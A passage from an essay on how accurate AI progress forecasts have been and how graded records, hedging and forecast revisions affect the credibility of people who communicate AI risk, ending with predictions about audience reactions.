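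A forecast can also be wrong because of one bad assumption, even when most of the others are close. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong quotes a review of an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to the review, she came close on how much companies would spend on computing and on what computing would cost. But she assumed that better algorithms would add about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%, and this error alone made her overall estimate wrong. Another comment notes that nobody can yet grade claims about a model's alignment the way people grade test scores.

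Accuracy about progress matters when someone's view of the danger depends on timing. In Field's survey, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Anyone who held that view because they expected slow progress has less reason to hold it after several years of faster progress than expected. That faster progress is not an argument against the view that powerful AI will arrive soon but people will control it.

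### Do audiences look at the record?

Nobody seems to have studied whether people who hear AI warnings look up the speaker's past forecasts. In the laboratory, though, participants who had to pay for information about an adviser's accuracy bought it less often when the adviser was confident.

Listeners can often find little record of whether past AI forecasts came true. State of AI Report, an annual review, says that most year-ahead commentary on AI is never checked. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Listeners can't judge calibration from these counts without knowing how confident the forecasters were in each forecast. Long-range essays are harder to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates the main predictions of a widely read 2024 essay as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early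 to judge.

Readers of a self-graded record also have to trust the grader. AI Futures Project chose the 65% figure because that figure gives each category of prediction the same weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group published all three numbers and explained why it preferred the lowest. A less careful group could report only the number that looked best, and most readers wouldn't notice.

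People who do follow a forecaster's record may misread honest revisions as failure. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. A similar forewarning protected health officials' credibility in an experiment during the pandemic. In January 2026, the group had already published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" of how its forecasts had changed, which suggests that some people were following the forecasts but found the changes confusing.

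### Predictions for people who communicate AI risk

The predictions below run roughly from the best supported to the most speculative.

- Adding a moderate numerical range to a best guess will barely change trust in the speaker. If there is an average effect, it will probably be smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. The prediction is less safe for ranges that reach very high, such as "1% to 50%".
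- Opening with "I'm not sure, but" will cost a speaker more than a range does, because listeners will take it as doubt about the speaker's own competence.
- A speaker who gives a confident forecast with a near deadline will lose credibility if the date passes quietly, and will lose more than one who hedged. A speaker with a deadline of 2100 won't face this test, which gives careless speakers a reason to prefer distant or vague deadlines.
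- Hedged warnings will do better with sceptics than with people who are already worried. Communicators who get most of their reactions from supporters may therefore see hedging punished, and wrongly conclude that the wider public dislikes it.
- Listeners will be less likely to hear "10%" as a measurement if the speaker calls it a personal judgment and names the evidence that would change it. This may also make the speaker seem more honest, but it could make the warning easier to dismiss.
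- Publishing a graded record will change few people's minds by itself. It should matter more if journalists put it next to the warning, where people see it without having to search.

Communicators should test such messages on audiences, because people who forecast AI well have forecast public opinion poorly. The AI Digest volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. The largest error that AI Futures Project found in its own scenario was also about public attention to AI, although the group wonders whether the survey question it used measures this well.
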